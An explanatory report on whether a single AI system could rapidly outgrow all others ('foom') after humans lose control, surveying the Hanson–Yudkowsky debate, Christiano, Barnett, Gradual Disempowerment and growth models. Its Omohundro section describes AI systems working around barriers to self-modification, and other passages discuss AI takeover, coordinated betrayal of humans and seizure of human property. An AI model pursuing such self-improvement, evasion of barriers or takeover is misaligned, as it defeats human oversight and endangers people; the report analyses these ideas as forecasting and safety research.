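# Will any AI system foom after humans have left the picture, and can we predict it?

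## What the question asks and why it matters

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), "foom" means that one AI system improves faster than anything else can match and ends up stronger than everything around it. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, carefully defined the word in 2023. By his definition, foom happens if at some point "while humans are still mostly in charge" a single AI agent, or a collective of AIs acting as one agent, quickly becomes much more powerful than the rest of civilisation combined. "Quickly" means that everyone else, including other AIs, either fails to notice until it is too late or could not stop it even if they wanted to. "Much more powerful" means that the system would win a direct fight against all the others with little risk.

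Unusually, Barnett's definition of foom excludes a superintelligence that takes over after ordinary AI has made humans obsolete. Suppose that unremarkable AI systems automate the economy over twenty years, that humans gradually lose every position that matters, and that in year twenty-one one AI system rapidly surpasses the others and takes over. By Barnett's definition, no foom has occurred. He argues that controlling a runaway AI would by then be the job of the AI systems running the world, which he calls our descendants, and that people today do not have to do it for them.

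This report is about the excluded case. A commenter raised it almost immediately under Barnett's post, objecting that who is in charge doesn't affect what recursive improvement physically does. Barnett replied that he did not really expect a foom in a world without human control either, but added that "predicting the very long-run is hard". He was giving an estimate and conceding that it might not be worth much, and these two points need separate treatment. Neither settles whether such a foom is possible. A possible foom may still be unlikely, and even a likely one may be impossible to forecast. The question also sets no deadline, so a foom ten thousand years after the last human decision would count.

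### Recursive self-improvement

Most foom stories rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

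Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small, the work may take a long time, and the next round may yield less. If each round yields less than the one before, progress can stall. Good also wrote of machines in general, without specifying whether one machine or a population of them would carry out the successive redesigns.

In Good's argument, humans only build the first ultraintelligent machine and hope that it is docile. Nothing after that requires them, as long as something else keeps supplying chips and electricity, so the argument also applies to a world that humans no longer run. Good was willing to guess that the first machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he would not guess how later ones would work. Ultraintelligent machines would design all of those, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles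 they will devise?" Any foom after humans have gone would happen in the period he declined to speculate about.

### Speed, dominance and level

Two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it contains a foom, because they define the word differently. The broader word "takeoff", meaning the way the world changes as powerful AI arrives, has the same problem. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) lists about a dozen usages, some of which have hardly anything in common. Definitions of foom differ mainly on how fast the change must be, whether one system must pull away from the rest, and how capable the winner must become.

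In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Both definitions measure only pace, so a takeoff could be fast by either one while thousands of firms and governments shared the gains.

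In a long run of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI would become dominant. Yudkowsky expected a single intelligence to outstrip the world's ability to control it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that Hanson also thought progress could be fast, with machine intelligence making the world economy double on a timescale of months, but he rejected the idea that one project, or a handful, would leave all the others behind. We can call his picture shared growth, meaning fast progress spread over many AI systems that trade, copy and compete, with none pulling decisively ahead. Yudkowsky's later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, has a section on whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed.

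Yudkowsky and Bostrom also defined the level a system must reach by comparison with humans. In 2008 Yudkowsky required a system that could deliver, in a short time, technology that would take humans decades, and Bostrom set his end point at a multiple of present-day humanity's capability. These measures make sense while humans are the competition, but not afterwards. A civilisation of AI systems might collectively pass Bostrom's mark before anything like a foom took place. Ordinary members of it might pass the mark too, in which case passing it would not set a system apart.

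From here on, "foom" therefore means that one AI system, or one tightly coordinated group of them, quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of its civilisation combined is at that time. If all the AIs in a civilisation become extremely powerful at about the same rate, none of them has foomed. A system that gains one per cent of the world's resources per century until it owns everything has not foomed either, because it is too slow, although the result for everyone else might be much the same.

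Speed and dominance are related, which is partly why people confuse them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *What I think if not why*, Hanson remarked that if a foom took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. One reply was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Another commenter added that the longer a foom takes, the greater the chance that a second one is under way somewhere else. So a slower foom is more likely to meet resistance or rivals, and therefore less likely to end in dominance.

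The same exchange suggests how to read "quickly" when the observers are AI systems. Bostrom's timescale of hours and days matters because human institutions need weeks to react. AI systems might need only seconds, so a three-day rise to power could seem slow to them and leave plenty of time to form a coalition. Barnett's wording, which ties speed to whether others can notice and respond, therefore fits this case better than any fixed length of time.

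### How humans leave the picture

In this report, "human exit" means the point after which humans no longer steer events. The clearest case is extinction. Humans might also survive without power, much as most animals do now. Or they might lose only their economic role, with machines doing all the work that matters while people still hold shares, draw incomes and vote. Whether this last case counts as an exit is debatable, since a government elected by humans could in principle still halt a dangerous project.

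The best-known argument that it would amount to one comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which is more important and easier to overlook, is that these systems have always depended on human labour and thought. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. Even a bad ideology needs living people to spread it, which limits how lethal it can become.

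If machines do all of this better and more cheaply, the limits disappear, even if no AI plots to remove them. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Fixing a problem in one area can create one in another. When a state taxes AI profits to support citizens who have no work, it solves an economic problem, but citizens lose the leverage they had as taxpayers and the state gains leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue and can ignore their populations.

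They separate a milder outcome from a worse one. In relative disempowerment, humans stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, through capital ownership or a basic income, but they control an ever smaller part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains that keep humans alive decay because no profitable business needs them. They consider extinction a plausible result. On this view, the forms of human exit can be stages of one process in which humans lose their work, then their influence, and possibly go extinct.

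The other route is sudden takeover. If one AI system seizes the world because its capabilities have far surpassed everybody else's, a foom has already happened. There is then little point in asking whether another will follow, because no substantial "rest of civilisation" remains to outgrow, unless the winner splits into factions or lets rivals develop. But Kulveit and colleagues mention another standard scenario, coordinated betrayal. If many AI systems turned on humans together and none was supreme, the victors would then have to deal with one another.

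The gradual route also ends in roughly this position, which is why the question is most open there. Human influence has passed to a great many AI systems, owned by or embedded in firms, armies and ministries. Many of these systems can do AI research, and none dominates. The competition that pushed humans out would not obviously stop once they are gone. One system might achieve runaway improvement, or the systems might go on sharing their gains indefinitely, agree to ban the attempt, or find little left to improve. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens to humans, and its argument does not make any of these outcomes more likely than the others.

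Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks advocates of the gradual route have made it look too smooth. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He says both contain only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in them do not organise, fight back or change their minds about what AI means, although people have often done so in the history of technology. He expects major social conflict, and he thinks anticipation of very advanced AI alone could set it off before such AI exists, after which the future might branch, reverse or jump.

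The criticism is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* responds to the objection that people would notice and resist by arguing that those who resist will lose out to those who do not, but it covers the pressures in far more depth than the resistance. Jedlička does not estimate how often resistance succeeds, and he describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic. If he is right, some gradual paths end with humans still in control, so the question of a later foom does not arise. Other paths might pass through a war or an emergency that concentrates AI in a few hands. Humans would then leave the picture with power already concentrated, which would favor a runaway more than power spread across many firms and ministries would.

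Jedlička also criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves without limit, assuming that scarce resources are the only external disruption. He has good grounds to call that unrealistic for the present, because technology develops inside a society that can interfere with it. The assumption looks less strange after humans have left the picture, because strikes, elections and public backlash would have gone or would no longer matter. Other AI systems would remain, and one of the main disputes is whether they would interfere as human societies do.

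### What depends on the answer

Barnett concluded that people should not prioritize solving problems their AI descendants will face, and should instead make sure those descendants have the right tools and share human interests. His critic in the discussion replied that ordinary AI systems become the most likely source of a foom as they grow more capable, so anyone who builds them indirectly causes it. Barnett asked what safeguard anyone could install now that would differ from ordinary AI safety work. The suggestion he got was a deliberately narrow AI that would only set up protection against a later runaway. Barnett thought such a machine would need powers he doubts any near-term system can have, and the critic conceded that nobody could build it in a world like the present one, so their views on what to do this year were fairly close.

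They disagreed more about how much there is to worry about. The word "later" can mislead here, because Barnett's claim is about the order of events and doesn't specify how many years would separate human exit from a foom. If AI systems do research much faster than people, the gap could be short enough for people alive at the exit to see the foom. Moreover, the descendants to whom he leaves the problem would be machines whose goals and rules humans helped shape. Some of those early choices might last a very long time, a possibility known as lock-in.

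A later foom would put at risk whatever settlement emerged from the transition. Humans who survive without power or work would depend on some arrangement, such as property that AI systems respect, a treaty, a constitutional guarantee, or a balance among many powers with different values, a few of which happen to like people. These arrangements hold because the other parties can retaliate against anyone who breaks them. A system that has foomed can, by definition, defeat all the others together, so nobody could force it to honour the old bargains. It might still honour them if doing so served its goals.

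In 2017 Hanson argued that society already copes with organisations far more powerful than any individual through law, competition, social norms and politics, without inspecting their motives. He expected that most AI systems could be controlled the same way, mainly by their owners. Foom would be an exception, because those institutions could not control a system that suddenly became more powerful than the rest of the world. Safety would then depend on the system having started from a safe design. On this view, a low probability of foom greatly weakens the case for society to work on AI risk now. The other reason he saw for such work was a wish to control all future generations tightly, which he thought would be very hard and not obviously worth doing.

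His argument depends on whether a foom might come soon, so it hardly addresses a foom after human exit. In *Foom Update*, a later restatement, he gave another reason to wait: attempts to control a thing usually depend on its details, and a person in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to prepare for a distant foom, but it is less of a problem for efforts to influence who or what will do the preparing.

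Hanson's conclusion also assumes that the usual institutions will keep protecting humans if there is no foom. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* disputes this, even granting his account of shared growth, in which AI advances peacefully in many places at once and humans live on what they own. It argues that keeping biological humans alive becomes an increasingly poor use of resources, and that people take property when the gain is large enough. Farmers displaced nomads by force instead of buying their land, and English landowners used force to enclose common land. Hanson answers that AI systems would hesitate to rob humans for fear of starting a general scramble among themselves. The essay replies that they need not fear this, because AI systems can share improvements with each other in a way that they cannot with humans, and so have less to gain from robbing each other.

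Two historical cases show that this can happen, not that it usually does. In an economy many times larger than today's, feeding and housing everyone might take a tiny fraction of output, so the temptation to seize that fraction might be weak. The dangerous period would be earlier, while humans still occupied a noticeable share of the land and energy that AI systems could use. Still, the essay shows that "no foom" does not imply "no danger", and *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If they are right, humans might have few holdings left to lose by the time a late foom occurred. The foom would then threaten the arrangements among the AI systems, along with any human values that some of those systems still carried.

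## The case that some AI system will eventually foom

Yudkowsky has made the fullest case for expecting a foom, but his case is about a world that humans still run. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he reframed Good's argument as a question about returns on investment: when a system uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence, does each gain lead to a further gain at least as large?

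Yudkowsky sorted the possible answers into three positions using a number from nuclear engineering, the multiplication factor k, which is roughly how many new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium gives rise to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. He said he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Better designs become exponentially harder to find, and millions of copies of a brilliant scientist get little more done than one. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above 1 and the result is shared growth. In an "intelligence explosion", the position he defends, k is well above 1 and each round of improvement is short, because the system rewrites its own software or acquires more computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

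### Where the threshold lies

Good's explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses every human at everything. Yudkowsky thinks much less would be enough, and he proposes a lower maximum for the ability needed. He imagines an AI as good at computer science as John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, but thinking faster and along many lines at once. He argues that if this AI can't build something better than itself, then neither can humans, so any foom that is possible at all should have started by the time AI reaches this level. The AI would not need to excel at anything else, and might, for instance, be poor at manipulating people.

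The threshold could be much lower. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence after searching through roughly 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, by a naive estimate that Yudkowsky cites. Human engineers search far more cleverly but have tried far fewer designs. An AI somewhere between the two might foom even though neither of them has, because it could immediately use each improvement to look for the next. Natural selection did not work this way, as *Homo erectus* did not help design *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky's median guess was that a foom takes much more than an improved compiler (a program that translates and tidies up other programs) and significantly less than the fast von Neumann. He said this guess came mostly from ignorance.

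In 2021 Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, agreed to describe AI progress as a slide, followed by an edge and a fall. During the slide, AI systems become much more capable as their builders add computing power and training. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know how fast this happens. The edge is the point where a system can keep improving itself without outside help, and the fall is when it then rapidly becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky is confident that a system that slides far enough will go over the edge, but much less confident about where the edge is.

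He expects few systems to stay near it for long, because a self-improving mind should either get stuck, as he thought all the AI of 2013 had, or break through. A mind making slow, steady progress on its own would keep moving towards the breakthrough.

To foom in the sense used here, a system must not only break through but also leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky expects this because fast growth magnifies small leads. A project seven days ahead of its nearest rival might, once its improvement took off, turn those seven days into a huge technological lead and use it to shut the rival down. At the extreme, if some trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no competitor would be likely to find it in the same five seconds. Yudkowsky considers that example implausible, but uses it to show that if returns are large enough, the leader wins almost regardless of other conditions.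 A great deal therefore depends on how large the returns are, and to judge that he relies heavily on the history of our species.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between the two species lies in how the brains work. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so humans would probably have appeared sooner if a bigger ape brain had been enough. Whatever the changes were, there cannot have been very many by evolutionary standards, yet they had an enormous effect, enabling humans to build nuclear reactors.

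He also sees no sign that the improvements were getting harder to find. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although he admits this is "incredibly oversimplified". He argues that if blind selection under steady pressure could keep producing gains, a mind that applied its own growing intelligence to the same problem should produce them faster and faster.

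The main reply comes from Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson with his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Christiano points out that evolution selected for leaving more offspring, and the ability to do science contributed almost nothing to that. Chimpanzees are useless as engineers because evolution never selected them for engineering. The sudden jump happened in a quality that evolution was not optimising, and such qualities often change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, do optimise for usefulness. If some simple change would make a chimp-like AI vastly more useful, they will look for it early and find cruder versions first, so the improvement will come gradually. Christiano says this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

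Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that the reply explains why evolution took the path it did but doesn't change what we can learn from the result. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could also do metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics. Chimpanzees, by his estimate, have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10 per cent of our impact. He concluded that there must be places in the space of possible minds where a small change in design brings a very large and broad gain. He saw no reason why aiming for usefulness should prevent engineers from finding one.

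Yudkowsky and Christiano could each be partly right. The human case is good evidence that sudden jumps in capability exist, but it is a single case, and it can't tell us how often well-funded competitors would leave such a jump undiscovered until someone made it all at once. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* set out to criticise Christiano's reply, but its author ended up moving only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. The same post notes that Christiano's gradual takeoff is itself much faster than any mainstream forecast. He and Yudkowsky almost entirely agree that AI will eventually improve AI at great speed, but disagree about whether the world will get a few strange years of warning.

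### Neutrons and mediocre self-improvers

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that feedback loops have thresholds. A quantity multiplied by 0.999 ten thousand times shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.001 ten thousand times grows about 22,000-fold. The two factors differ by only 0.2 per cent, so a small improvement in a system's ability to improve itself could have an enormous effect on how capable it eventually becomes.

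Enrico Fermi's experiment in Chicago in December 1942, the first human-made chain reaction, is a physical example of this. His team built a pile of uranium and graphite and pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered one more pull and correctly predicted that the count would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the promptly released neutrons alone had reached the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

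Christiano replies that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. He expects AI systems to make research somewhat faster at first, and eventually to double the pace of the whole field. The pace might then double again in six months, and again three months later. Observers would see the acceleration coming, because AI would be only about as productive as human researchers when it overtook them, and so would be making progress at a human speed. Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or an hour, before the great one. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building crude AI, which is a very short time by the standards of evolution.

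A threshold at k = 1 separates processes that die out from processes that don't. But a process that has only just crossed it grows slowly, and at k = 1.001 it takes 693 rounds to double. How long that is depends on the generation time, which is the time from one improved system to the next. Doubling would take 58 years with month-long rounds and 29 days with hour-long ones. So crossing the threshold is not enough to produce a foom. The returns also have to keep rising afterwards, or the rounds have to be very short. Whether they would is a question about growth equations that needs separate treatment.

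Even if k rises above 1, it may later fall back below it. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes self-improvement as an S-curve. At the bottom the AI systems are too weak to help much, in the middle each unit of intelligence put in yields more than one, and at the top further improvements are very hard to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Anyone who expects a foom long after humans have gone has to assume that the middle part of the curve is still ahead then, or that a new one will begin.

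### A motive for almost any goal

Even if a foom is possible, some system has to attempt the improvements that lead to it. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. A system can pursue its goal by acting on the world, or by changing its own software and hardware so that all its later actions work better. Omohundro stresses that such a change benefits the system over its entire future. This reasoning applies to almost any goal. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to become a better reasoner, and so does one whose goal is to cure diseases.

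In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro added that attempts to stop such systems from modifying themselves would probably fail. If the designers deny a system access to its own code, it has a reason to treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to modifying itself, it might build another machine to do what it will not do itself, or add a new layer on top of its old code and modify that. He also said that these systems would deliberate carefully before changing themselves, because a change that subtly altered their goals could lead to a future that their current goals rate as very bad. That caution might stop some of them from modifying themselves at all, which is the basis of a separate case against a foom.

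The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives some exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible. It also says that the weaker of two AIs with the same goal might destroy itself to make way for the stronger. These are odd goals, and a civilisation with many AI systems would presumably contain plenty without them.

Philosophers now usually discuss Omohundro's idea as part of "instrumental convergence", the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information and cognitive self-enhancement among the proposed means, and explains that the thesis is attractive because it would let us predict something about an agent without knowing its final goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026)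 examines the leading defences of the thesis, including theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the usual argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence.

His criticism matters less here, because runaway improvement will be attempted if even one system among very many has a reason to try and isn't prevented, even if most are content as they are. But Omohundro's argument can't show that one system would come to dominate. It gives nearly every AI system the same reason to improve, so they could just as well all grow together. A system that wants to be more capable might also simply buy a better component from another system.

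### When AI systems are the builders

Yudkowsky and Christiano were both thinking about a world in which humans do most of the research until shortly before the foom. Without humans, some arguments for a foom hold up better than others.

Yudkowsky's confidence rests partly on how bad humans are at thinking. Most of us cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads, and we write computer programs with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows. We cannot enlarge those brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do both. That is a good reason to expect AI to outgrow humans, but after humans have left the picture, the competitors are AI systems too. They can also copy themselves, inspect their own code and run on more hardware, so none of these abilities would distinguish an AI that might foom from its competitors.

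The chimpanzee comparison still supports a late foom, but more weakly. It concerns which minds are possible, so it applies no matter who is searching for them. However, the jump from chimpanzees ended at roughly human level, and the AI systems that run a civilisation will already be past that. A late foom would require another such jump higher up, which humans have never observed and have no particular evidence for or against. Christiano's reply also applies fairly well here. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a commenter defending it argued that the important thing is what the builders select for, however clumsily they do it. AI builders that judged their successors by usefulness would also tend to find large gains early and in pieces. If they selected for something else, such as loyalty or predictability,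 they might leave a large gain in raw ability unexploited for a long time.

Christiano allowed for something close to this in the 2021 discussion, when he said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. He was talking about humans, but the same could happen to a civilisation of machines that held back for five hundred years. Its general science and stock of computers might keep growing meanwhile, and the first defector could then make several centuries' worth of postponed improvements at once. A ban would lower the chance of a foom in any ordinary year but make the consequences of breaking the ban worse.

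The threshold argument changes most. If Yudkowsky's ceiling is right, a civilisation whose ordinary researchers are all as good as a fast von Neumann has already crossed the threshold collectively. Either the resulting growth produced a foom, or it was spread over many systems, or the returns were too small for an explosion. A later foom would need a further threshold, which one system could cross so quickly that the others could not follow. Yudkowsky's argument about magnified leads is meant for this situation, but seven days is a long time for rivals that think at machine speed and can copy a stolen program in minutes.

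Omohundro's argument is the least affected, since it never mentioned human researchers. But his claim that barriers won't hold assumes that the system is cleverer than whoever built them, which may be false when other AI systems build and watch the barriers.

### The argument from unlimited time

None of this shows that a late foom is likely in any given century. Someone who expects one can reply that it doesn't have to be, because there are a great many centuries. Yudkowsky made a similar argument on a shorter timescale. He considers an AI irrelevant if it would need centuries to reach superintelligence, because the civilisation around it will keep "flipping through the deck" of projects until it finds a faster one, unless every possible path takes centuries. With unlimited time, it seems that every possible project must eventually be tried, including any that would foom.

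Whether this works depends on the chance of a foom in each year. Let hₙ be the chance that a foom happens in year n if none has happened before. The chance of n years without a foom is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). If the yearly chances add up without limit, this product shrinks to zero as n grows. If their sum is finite and no single year makes a foom certain, the product levels off above zero, and that limit is the chance that no foom ever happens. The figures below are invented to illustrate the difference. Nobody has measured any such yearly chance.

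| Yearly chance of a foom | Total after 1,000 years | Total after 10,000 years | Total with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 63% | 99.995% | 100% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every century | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Starts at about 0.1% and falls slowly, as 1/(1,000 + n) in year n | 50% | 91% | 100% |

In the halving case, almost all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and the next million years add almost nothing. (The 13 per cent assumes a smooth decline. If the chance stays level within each century and then halves, the total is about 18 per cent.) In the slowly falling case, the yearly chance also heads towards zero, but the total still reaches certainty. So a falling chance makes an eventual foom less than certain only if it falls fast enough.

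The yearly chance of a foom should probably fall as years pass without one, because a long run of failures would be evidence that fooms are hard or impossible. If the chance stayed constant, a civilisation that had done AI research for 10,000 years without a foom should be as worried about next year as it was about the first. One way to estimate how fast it falls is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures and no successes, at 1/(n + 2). Yudkowsky applied this rule to AI designs that push past the frontier of earlier ones. Since none so far had started a foom, he gave the next one much less than a 50 per cent chance of doing so, but he gave a much higher chance that some design would do so over the coming decades.

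The third row of the table applies Laplace's rule indefinitely, for someone who has already seen 999 years without a foom. This doesn't prove that a foom must eventually come, because the rule starts by treating every underlying chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so gives no weight to the possibility that the chance is exactly zero. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent probability that no system can ever foom in a mature AI civilisation can't put the probability of an eventual foom above 60 per cent, however long the period considered.

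A design that would let one system overwhelm the others also gets harder to find over time, because the rest of the civilisation keeps improving. A design that would have been enough in the first century after humans left might be unremarkable in the tenth. But Yudkowsky argues that undiscovered science should raise our estimate of what later systems can do, because intelligent agents seek out discoveries that help them and ignore useless ones. Each major discovery might give some system a new chance to pull ahead. This would keep up the chance of a foom each year while major discoveries continue, but that chance might disappear if physical limits put an end to them.

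A foom might also never happen because the AI civilisation destroys itself first or settles on rules that permanently prevent one. Suppose the yearly chance of a foom stays at 0.1 per cent and the yearly chance of an event like these stays at 0.2 per cent. Then a foom would come first in only about one case in three, however long the wait. The conclusion that a foom will eventually happen requires that the civilisation lasts, that opportunities for a foom keep arising, and that the sum of their chances grows without limit.

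Even then, we could be nearly certain that a foom will happen and still know very little about when. If the chance were a constant 0.1 per cent each year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of a foom within the first 51 years, and a 5 per cent chance that it would take about 3,000 years or more.

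## The case that AI growth will be shared rather than captured by one system

The yearly chance of a foom could stay very small for a very long time if a single system hardly ever outgrows the economy it depends on. Hanson argued in 2008 that systems hardly ever do, and much of his case suits a world run by machines better than the world he was discussing. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point about single systems near the end of their exchange, writing that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. He could imagine many AI projects trading improvements, taking off at the same pace and consuming the biosphere together. That would be a catastrophe for humans but not a foom, because no AI would have left the others behind.

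### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at their work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

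Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. Cutting and pasting makes typing easier but doesn't change the brain that thinks of the sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. An AI, by contrast, could improve the part that does the thinking. This is a good answer, and it makes Engelbart's failure weak evidence about AI. But Yudkowsky added that for a fast local takeoff, a system has to contain as much as possible of whatever drives its improvement, which helps Hanson's case.

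Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose a project consists of sequential steps, and a system does a fraction f of the work itself and makes that part s times as fast. The whole project then goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. If the system does half the work, even infinite speed on that half only doubles the overall pace. The maximum speedup is 10 times if it does 90 per cent of the work, and 100 times if it does 99 per cent. Even a brilliant AI will improve at roughly the pace of other firms if it has to wait for their chips, electricity and test results.

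Hanson thought that people who write about the future tend to underrate this dependence. In a 1999 essay that he reused in the debate, he complained of "dreams of autarky", such as space colonies that need nothing from Earth and small groups whose technology advances without anyone else's. He wrote that groups that trade stay far ahead of isolated groups, even though both become more capable over time.

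By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the disagreement was mainly about whether architecture or content matters more. Architecture is the few design choices that affect everything else in a system, and content is its many small, separable parts. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards that let them exchange it, the whole sector may grow very quickly, but one project can hardly leave the rest behind. A foom would need a dense series of architectural insights, each powerful enough to help find the next. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he considered even that "nowhere near enough".

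Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could exchange much content, because two AIs that separately learned what an apple is would store the idea in what amounts to different languages. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out with a wide variety of designs and then converge on standards.

Later events partly contradicted both men. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he preferred Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense. Language models that learned from raw text have since far surpassed Cyc. But rival companies build those models on closely related architectures and quickly adopt each other's methods, which is the convergence Hanson predicted.

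### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson bases his expectation that AI will speed up the whole economy on his reading of history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth describe the record well, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

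| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years looks too fast because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. In his model, the change from farming to industry is so gradual that it was still incomplete, and growth was heading towards the 6.3-year pace.

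To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. He took two speedup ratios from the table and a third from comparing hunting with the earlier growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his example, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

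The forecast depends heavily on which curve one fits. A second model in the same paper, a sum of four exponentials, puts the next doubling time between about 18 days and four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 announcement, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), a later version of the paper, he expected a doubling time measured in days but wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" it.

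Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The preferred model found almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but dated the transition to about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models predict speeds better than dates. However, industry was already well under way by 1900, so the check does not show whether anyone could predict a new mode before it starts. Three ratios are also a tiny sample, and one of them concerns brains, not output. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth may instead have accelerated continuously, without separate modes.

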